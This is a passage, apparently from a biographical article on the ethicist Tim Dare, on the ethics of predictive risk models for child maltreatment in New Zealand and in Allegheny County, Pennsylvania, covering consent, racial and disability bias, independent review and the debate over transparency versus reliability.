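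Downie, the Canadian reviewer, pressed him hardest on consent. She asked whether people filling in the forms understood that their information could mark them as a high risk for child maltreatment, and doubted that they did. Dare quotes her question in the final version and agrees she is probably right. She also wanted MSD to justify every invasion of privacy, keep ethicists involved in putting the model into practice, and check after five years that it was meeting the conditions. None of these proposals appears in the 17 recommendations.

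The third reviewer was Justin Oakley of Monash University, who had taken the opposite side from Dare over the eviction of the artists' cooperative. In his *Referee report on Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment* (2013), he suggested that Dare might even be too worried about burdening people because they belong to a high-risk group. He observed that drivers under 25 pay more for insurance, although many never cause an accident. The analogy is imperfect, because a higher premium does not imply that the driver is a bad parent.

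These reviewers could test Dare's reasoning, but like him they accepted the model's accuracy without checking it. MSD obtained separate reviews of the later feasibility study and lists them in *Predictive Modelling*.

### The separate Māori review

MSD first proposed that Dare's review also cover the cultural issues. He declined, saying he lacked both the expertise and the necessary standing among the communities concerned. MSD commissioned a separate report, Blank, Cram and colleagues (2013), *Ethical Issues for Māori in Predictive Risk Modelling to Identify New-Born Children*. Dare and Vaithianathan were two of its six authors, so it was not wholly independent of the project either.

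The report applies Te Ara Tika, a Māori framework for research ethics, and notes that Māori made up 61% of the children with a substantiated finding by age five. Good targeted services could therefore help Māori most, but mistakes would also harm them most. A particular concern in the report was hyper-vigilance, in which social workers see more of flagged families and might then be more likely to find maltreatment. This could rescue a child or lead to a false accusation or a wrongful removal. Many Māori families already associate child welfare agencies with generations of child removal.

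About 2,000 Māori babies a year would count as high risk, enough to occupy every Māori worker available for preventive services. Blank and colleagues called for a study of the gaps in those services, and for consultation with iwi (tribes) once MSD had a definite plan. They warned against treating structural problems such as poor housing as parents' failings.

The Māori review was more cautious than Dare had been on his own. He had judged the benefits sufficient if MSD met his conditions, but the review left it to Māori to decide whether the benefits outweighed the risks. It also accepted that the model could not meet the highest standard in Te Ara Tika, which requires Māori control, because a government department would run it.

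### Keddell's objections

Emily Keddell, a senior lecturer in social work at the University of Otago, was one of the model's main academic critics. In a 2015 article, she argued that the model would use people's information without consent and stigmatise them without clear evidence of a benefit. She also feared that it would reduce a social problem to a matter of risky individuals.

Her most important objection is that the model predicts substantiated findings, which are decisions by an agency and not direct measures of maltreatment. Before a finding is made, somebody has to notice the child and make a report, and a social worker has to decide that the evidence is good enough. She returned to the subject in *Substantiation Decision-Making and Risk Prediction in Child Protection Systems* (2016). A post on Reimagining Social Work, a New Zealand blog, likewise argues that the model would reproduce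 existing bias and social workers' habits in substantiating reports.

Suppose two mothers neglect their children equally, but one is on a benefit and often deals with officials, while the other has money and little contact with them. The first is more likely to have a finding of maltreatment made against her, so a model trained on findings will rate people like her as higher risk. Testing the model on the other 30% of the sample would not reveal this error, because those findings came from the same agency. The AUC of 76% measures how well the model predicts official decisions, and may be a poor guide to how well it predicts harm.

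The predictors add to this worry. According to Blank and colleagues, the strongest ones in a later version included whether child protection services had previously dealt with the family's other children, and whether they had dealt with the caregiver as a child. Such contact may reflect real danger, but it may also show that agencies keep returning to families they know.

Dare and his co-authors had conceded part of this before Keddell's articles appeared. The 2012 team used the term "maltreatment finding" to remind readers that the outcome was administrative, and warned that much maltreatment stays hidden. Dare acknowledges the same limits in his review. He adds that social workers already have preconceptions about families, and that a rigorous score could give them something to check those preconceptions against. But if the same preconceptions helped to produce the findings, the score will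 tend to confirm them. Dare also wanted the model to cover families who were not on benefits, which would include more families without changing what counts as a finding.

The reply on poverty is stronger. Blank and colleagues doubted that the state could choose families well based on poverty alone, and the 2012 figures support them, since only 13% of the children on benefits had a finding of maltreatment. Dare, Vaithianathan and Irene de Haan, another member of the 2012 team, also wrote a 2014 article whose title asks whether reducing poverty is enough. Still, a government can reduce poverty without identifying which poor parents are dangerous. The Māori review mentions an American housing voucher scheme that reportedly kept 7,500 children out of foster care or returned them to their families.

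### What the government did with the model

The government had included predictive modelling in its 2012 White Paper for Vulnerable Children, subject to further work on feasibility and ethics. MSD then extended the model to nearly all newborns. MSD's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling* adopts Dare's conclusion almost word for word but does not mention the 17 recommendations.

In November 2014, MSD applied to an ethics committee for approval to test the model on the roughly 60,000 children born in 2015. Researchers would score the babies, wait two years, and see how many of those rated high risk had come to the attention of the authorities. MSD had commissioned two academics to give the committee differing views, as McLean reports in *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*. Aron Shlonsky of the University of Melbourne found the project "very compelling", though he warned that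 it would be in vain without effective services. Nevil Pierse, a public health statistician at Otago, wanted the whole programme stopped. He called it an excuse for inaction on the causes of abuse, and thought it might at best confirm what CYF already believed.

The incoming minister, Anne Tolley, had the application withdrawn soon after MSD lodged it. Her reason became public in July 2015, when journalists reported her note on the briefing papers: "Not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats". She objected that researchers would watch children they believed to be in danger without acting to prevent harm.

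MSD replied that every child would still have received the usual services, and that CYF and the police would have acted on any report. There was also a scientific reason not to intervene, because helping the high-risk families would have made it harder to tell whether the predictions were right. But Tolley had identified a real difficulty, since Dare's argument that it is better to know about a need applies most clearly when nobody can yet meet it, and here the researchers would have had names and scores that others might have used to help.

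Tolley also doubted the model's original purpose. According to Vine's *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling* (2015), she thought it unlikely that the government would use it on children nobody had reported to CYF, and could not imagine officials with clipboards knocking on doors to offer help. MSD turned to the smaller question of whether a score could help social workers decide how to respond to a report of abuse. It planned a test with 20 old, anonymised cases. One group of social workers would see the scores and another would not, and MSD would compare both groups' decisions with those an expert panel had agreed were best.

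Reimagining Social Work's *Children at risk and the ethics of predictive risk assessment* reports Vaithianathan's objection that it was unethical of MSD not to use the tool to find children early, as she had intended. The new plan did reduce some of the dangers that Dare had identified, since MSD would keep no list of high-risk children and would look up a child's records only after someone had reported a concern. But it also gave up the early, voluntary help that had been his main reason for supporting the model, and the score would now be used when the agency might soon use its legal powers against the family.

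By the end of 2015 MSD had not used the model to make decisions about real families. It continued to study the narrower use. The Evidence Centre's *Enhancing intake decision-making for social workers* (2017) describes a later trial of a statistical risk tool at CYF's national contact centre. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) in Pennsylvania would apply the same idea to calls about real children.

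## Advice in Allegheny County and in New Zealand ministries since 2016

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has about 1.2 million people, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) in August 2016. Rhema Vaithianathan, who had led the work on the New Zealand model, also led the team that built the AFST. The county asked Dare to review the ethics of the tool with Eileen Gambrill, a professor of child and family studies at the University of California, Berkeley. Their analysis is dated April 2017, after the county had begun using the tool, but discusses it as a proposal.

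### How the tool works

Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every report of child abuse. For less serious reports, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, the staff who take the calls decide whether to investigate. The AFST score affects only this decision.

Before 2016, staff searched the county's records by hand and had no standard way to weigh what they found. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, staff dismissed 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones. If a model assigned the risk categories, these figures measure how often staff disagreed with the model, not how often they were wrong.

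The developers started from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014, with 800 items of information available for each, according to the county's review of research on the tool (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The model estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, but the county dropped this because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

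The model scores every child in the household from 1 to 20, and the call screener's decision depends on the highest score. If that score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the software selects an investigation by default. If it is 12 or less and all the children are at least seven, the default is to dismiss the report. Supervisors can override either default. The investigator who visits the family does not see the score.

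### Consent, race and the duty to be accurate

In *Ethical Analysis*, Dare and Gambrill (2017) doubt that an agency can obtain meaningful consent to combine records that people gave for other purposes, sometimes with no choice. They therefore put great weight on when a family is scored. When a child is born, nobody has a particular reason to suspect the parents, so nothing justifies setting aside the usual need for consent. A call to the hotline gives at least some reason to look further, and scoring only after a call means opening far fewer families' records.

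They add that if staff may already look at these records, the tool just makes a permitted practice more effective. They recognise that this argument depends on whether a diligent screener could have found the same information. A screener could read each record but could hardly work out how hundreds of items together affect the chance of removal, so the score is new information about the family, even if every item behind it was already on record. A call is also weak evidence by itself, since a spiteful neighbour can make one.

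Race was a harder problem. Black children in the county were almost three times as likely as white children to have contact with the child welfare system. If bias explained part of this difference, a model trained on the county's records could reproduce that bias. Dare and Gambrill compare the problem with predictive policing. American police stop and search young black men more often, so they find more drugs on them, and a model trained on arrests rates them as riskier.

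They think the AFST differs from the police search because a high score leads the county to send someone to find out whether the child is in danger and to help if so, whereas the police search is not meant to prevent future searches. They also cite the developers' finding that screeners were more inclined to dismiss reports about black children when the rules required a home visit first, so better information seemed to correct some of the bias.

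This answer depends on the visit being fair and helpful. A police search also establishes whether a man is carrying drugs, but it still burdens those who are not. An investigation can also lead to the outcome that the model predicts. If investigators and judges are more willing to remove black children, their decisions will appear to confirm the scores.

The county has to decide which calls to investigate with or without a model, and a more accurate method wrongly flags fewer families and misses fewer children in danger. Dare and Gambrill therefore see an ethical problem in declining to use the most accurate tool, and find it hard to imagine an argument against using it.

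Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, object that the analysis covers only questions of accuracy, not whether poverty should count as a risk. Dare and Gambrill do mention poverty, suggesting that racial gaps might reflect greater need among poorer families. But even if the gaps reflect need, it is still an open question whether the state should hold signs of poverty against a parent. Better prediction cannot settle that, because poverty may predict removal very well.

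### The conditions and the county's response

Dare and Gambrill's approval depended on how the county used the tool. They wanted staff trained on the model's errors and on confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only evidence that fits one's existing beliefs. They kept Dare's 2013 conditions that only trained people who needed the results should see them and that families should get support rather than punishment. They also questioned the value of better prediction if the services that followed did not work. They said the county should monitor the tool continuously and should not treat it as a chance to cut spending on child protection.

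In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), Allegheny County's Department of Human Services accepted most of this advice. It gave staff three hours of training with real cases, restricted access to the scores, and hired two outside organisations to evaluate the tool. Its policy was that a score should never override a worker's judgement.

On other points the county did less than the reviewers had asked. They had requested rules on using information about relatives who were only marginally involved, but the county concluded that consent and privacy were not relevant concerns. It agreed that prediction must lead to effective services, but said its immediate concern was choosing the right children to investigate, and it made no promise about funding. Although the reviewers had cited evidence that compulsory home visits reduced disparities, the county lowered the age below which visits were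 compulsory. It also gave staff more freedom to visit children of any age.

The county described the reviewers as independent. Richard Wexler, who directs the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, an American group critical of child removal, disputed this in a newspaper letter. Wexler (2018) wrote that one reviewer was a faculty colleague and co-author of one of the tool's designers. The county places Vaithianathan at Auckland University of Technology, not Dare's university, but she and Dare had written together on predicting maltreatment in New Zealand. Irene de Haan, a co-author of one of those papers, was also on the Allegheny team. Gambrill's part in the review only partly resolves this problem.

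### Evidence from the tool in use

Later research gives some support to the claim that the tool would not worsen racial disparities. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied reports from between 2010 and 2020. Before the tool, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a black child than one involving a white child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points and the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%. For removals, the researchers also compared the discretionary reports with abuse reports, which the county always investigates, to rule out the influence of other changes that affected black and white families differently.

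An earlier draft, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023), discloses that two of its three authors had built the tool under contract. It also suggests that the gap narrowed because the county began to investigate more of the white children with high scores. This is fairer, but those families are better off only if the investigations did some good. The 2026 article finds that errors fell for both races, but it defines errors by whether a child was later removed, so it cannot show whether the removals were justified.

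A separate evaluation from Stanford University found changes in the same direction. In Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), the county reports that the racial gap in investigations shrank by 32% and the gap in removals disappeared. However, the only change in a racial gap that the county marks as statistically significant is the narrowing in how often it opened a case. The period studied included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, which makes comparison with earlier years less certain.

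Critics such as Pandey and Saxena cite other figures, from a 2022 analysis which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity in investigations and that screeners reduced it to 9%. Rittenhouse and her co-authors call the 20% figure purely theoretical because the county never meant the tool to work without staff. Both findings can be true, since staff may make fairer decisions with the tool than without it even if the tool would do worse by itself. In that case, the results support Dare and Gambrill's insistence on professional judgement more than their faith in accuracy.

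The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) audited the tool with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). The ACLU reports that the tool could lead the county to investigate black families at a higher rate than others. The auditors also objected to predictors that a family can never change, such as some kinds of past contact with public agencies. They concluded that these predictors put families under "permanent suspicion" with no recourse (HRDAG 2023). Dare and Gambrill propose safeguards for the staff who use a score, but no way for a parent to challenge one.

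Disability raises a similar issue. The county told reporters that it had used disability-related data because they helped predict removal, and that it had sometimes taken such data out, according to Fortune (2023). Robyn Powell, a law professor quoted in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, argues that American disability law forbids public bodies from using such screening criteria. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's developers, replies that every child welfare risk tool she knows of considers parents' mental health and drug use. If Powell is right, the law could require the county to leave out disability data even if that made the predictions less accurate.

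The same article describes Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who both have disabilities. The county took their baby in 2021 after a hospital had treated her for dehydration. Their lawyer said that a caseworker told them "the machine" had labelled them high-risk, although caseworkers are not supposed to see the score. The lawyer also said that the Justice Department had opened an investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment. If the account is accurate, the limits on access to the score failed in the Hackneys' case, but one couple's experience cannot show that the tool discriminates.

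The evidence on training is also mixed. Researchers who interviewed screeners found that the screeners did not know which data the model used or how it weighted the data. Some reran the model with slightly different data to work this out, and some felt pressure to follow it. But when a fault produced wrong scores in the first year, screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the wrong ones they saw, so they were evidently also relying on other information.

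Allegheny County still uses the AFST, and its Department of Human Services still cites Dare and Gambrill's approval on its current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The department now describes the score there as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", although the county's 2024 paper defines the outcome as a court-ordered removal. The difference matters because, as Emily Keddell had argued in New Zealand, an official decision is not a direct measure of harm.

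### Hello Baby

Dare and Gambrill had considered scoring at birth harder to justify, but the county later built a model, Hello Baby, that scores families when a child is born. It uses existing records to identify which families with newborns should be offered extra support. *AI Mismatches* (2025) describes its three tiers of services, which are meant to get help to families in need early.

Michael Veale of University College London and Deborah Daro of Chapin Hall, a research centre at the University of Chicago, reviewed this model, and the county replied in its *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020). Hospital staff give parents a leaflet explaining how to opt out of scoring, and the county posts them a second notice. Parents who miss both can still decline the services. The county said that refusal would not affect a family's child welfare case, a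 protection missing from Dare's 2013 recommendations.

This is close to the early, voluntary help that Dare had supported in New Zealand. Opting out is still weaker than consent, because a parent who never reads the leaflet gets a score anyway. Veale wanted the county to promise never to use the model to start investigations. The county agreed, but admitted that a caseworker might guess a family's risk from the services the family received. When he asked for a binding public pledge that the model's purpose would not expand, the county referred the matter to a local task force on algorithms.

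### Advice to New Zealand ministries

Dare continued to advise the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) after it stopped short of using the child maltreatment model. According to The Conversation, MSD employed him to advise on data ethics and develop review processes for proposed uses of client data. He first assessed proposals one at a time, and later helped create a standard process, the Privacy, Human Rights and Ethics Framework (PHRaE).

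As Dare describes it in the University of Auckland profile, the framework is meant to identify a proposal's risks early and remove them by changing the design where possible. MSD then decides whether the benefits outweigh the remaining risks. Suppose MSD wanted to search benefit records for people missing a payment they qualified for. One risk is that a letter might reveal a client's affairs to someone else in the house, which MSD could avoid by letting clients choose how it contacts them. Searching the records of people who had never agreed to it would be harder to avoid, so MSD would have to weigh that intrusion against the value of the missing payments.

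The main advantage is that advice comes early enough to affect what an agency builds, whereas Dare's 2013 review assessed a model that researchers had already built. But the process is designed to inform MSD's decision, and MSD is judging its own proposals. Like Dare's 2013 review, the process also weighs rights against benefits instead of treating rights as firm limits.

Dare has a more specific role at the Ministry of Education, where he gives feedback on projects under ethical review. Rhona Orr, an ethics adviser there, described the process in an interview published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2025), a New Zealand government body. A diagram helps staff decide whether a project needs review. The application form asks about the project's benefits, the groups it affects, and whether it respects Māori rights over data. When the review ends, the ministry's leadership, the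 applicant and the applicant's manager receive a document that sets out their ethical obligations and includes Dare's feedback. The ministry also keeps a register of the answers, which it plans to open to staff so that they can share lessons and notice when researchers are asking too much of the same schools.

Dare also led a research project on the ethics of predictive modelling in social policy, funded by a grant from the Marsden Fund, which the Royal Society of New Zealand administers. The project started from the view that the ability to find patterns and predict outcomes had advanced beyond people's understanding of the ethical risks. It ran from 2018 to 2020 according to his University of Auckland profile, and from 2019 to 2021 according to his profile on The Conversation. Neither profile names any publications from the project.

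### Reliability and transparency

During these years, Dare questioned the principle, accepted by most writers on data ethics, that people should be able to understand how an automated system reaches its results. European rules entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner and national statistics office had also called for explanations in plain language.

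In his 2018 article, Dare gives two reasons for wanting transparency. If nobody understands a system, it may rely on improper correlations without anyone noticing, and nobody will know how to repair it when it fails. Explanation is also a form of respect, since we treat people as moral agents by giving them reasons.

Dare then considers a doctor taking his temperature. He roughly understands how a mercury thermometer works, but he doesn't understand a digital one, and the doctor probably doesn't either. He argues that this doesn't matter if they have evidence that it gives the right temperature. He thinks the same is true even when nobody understands how a device works. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) depends on quantum mechanics, which the physicist Richard Feynman said nobody understands, yet we rightly rely on the scans because they are accurate. Giving patients evidence of accuracy can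 also be respectful, because a patient who asks about a scan usually wants to know whether it works rather than how.

Dare developed the argument in a 2020 public lecture. According to the summary on The Big Q, a website that carries academic talks, he argued that we should care more about reliability and about how automated systems compare ethically with other ways of doing the same work.

The best reply is that a thermometer can be tested in boiling water, and a surgeon can find out whether a tumour is where the scan showed it. Nobody can check the AFST so directly against danger to a child. The county can compare its scores with later removals, but those are decisions by people whose judgement may share the bias in the records. The scores could therefore predict removals well without measuring danger accurately.

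In a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, giving screeners access to the scores reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. This is much better evidence for Dare's position than removal figures are, because hospital visits do not depend on a child protection agency's decisions in the way that removals do. It is weaker evidence about neglect, which makes up most of the reports that the AFST scores but often leaves no injury.

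Dare concedes that biased records can mislead a system, and that people still need to detect improper correlations and find out what has gone wrong when a system proves unreliable, but he says it is unclear how much transparency these tasks require, and of what kind. For the AFST they would require a good deal, because a high rate of correct predictions cannot show whether the model treats disability or poverty as a danger, so someone has to examine the predictors.

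His point about respect also applies better to patients than to parents. A patient and a doctor both want an accurate scan, and the patient can usually refuse treatment. A parent facing an investigation may need to dispute the score, and she cannot tell from evidence that the model is right about most families whether it is wrong about hers. Anjana Samant, an ACLU lawyer, told the ABA Journal that the organisation knew of no agency that gave parents under investigation their score.
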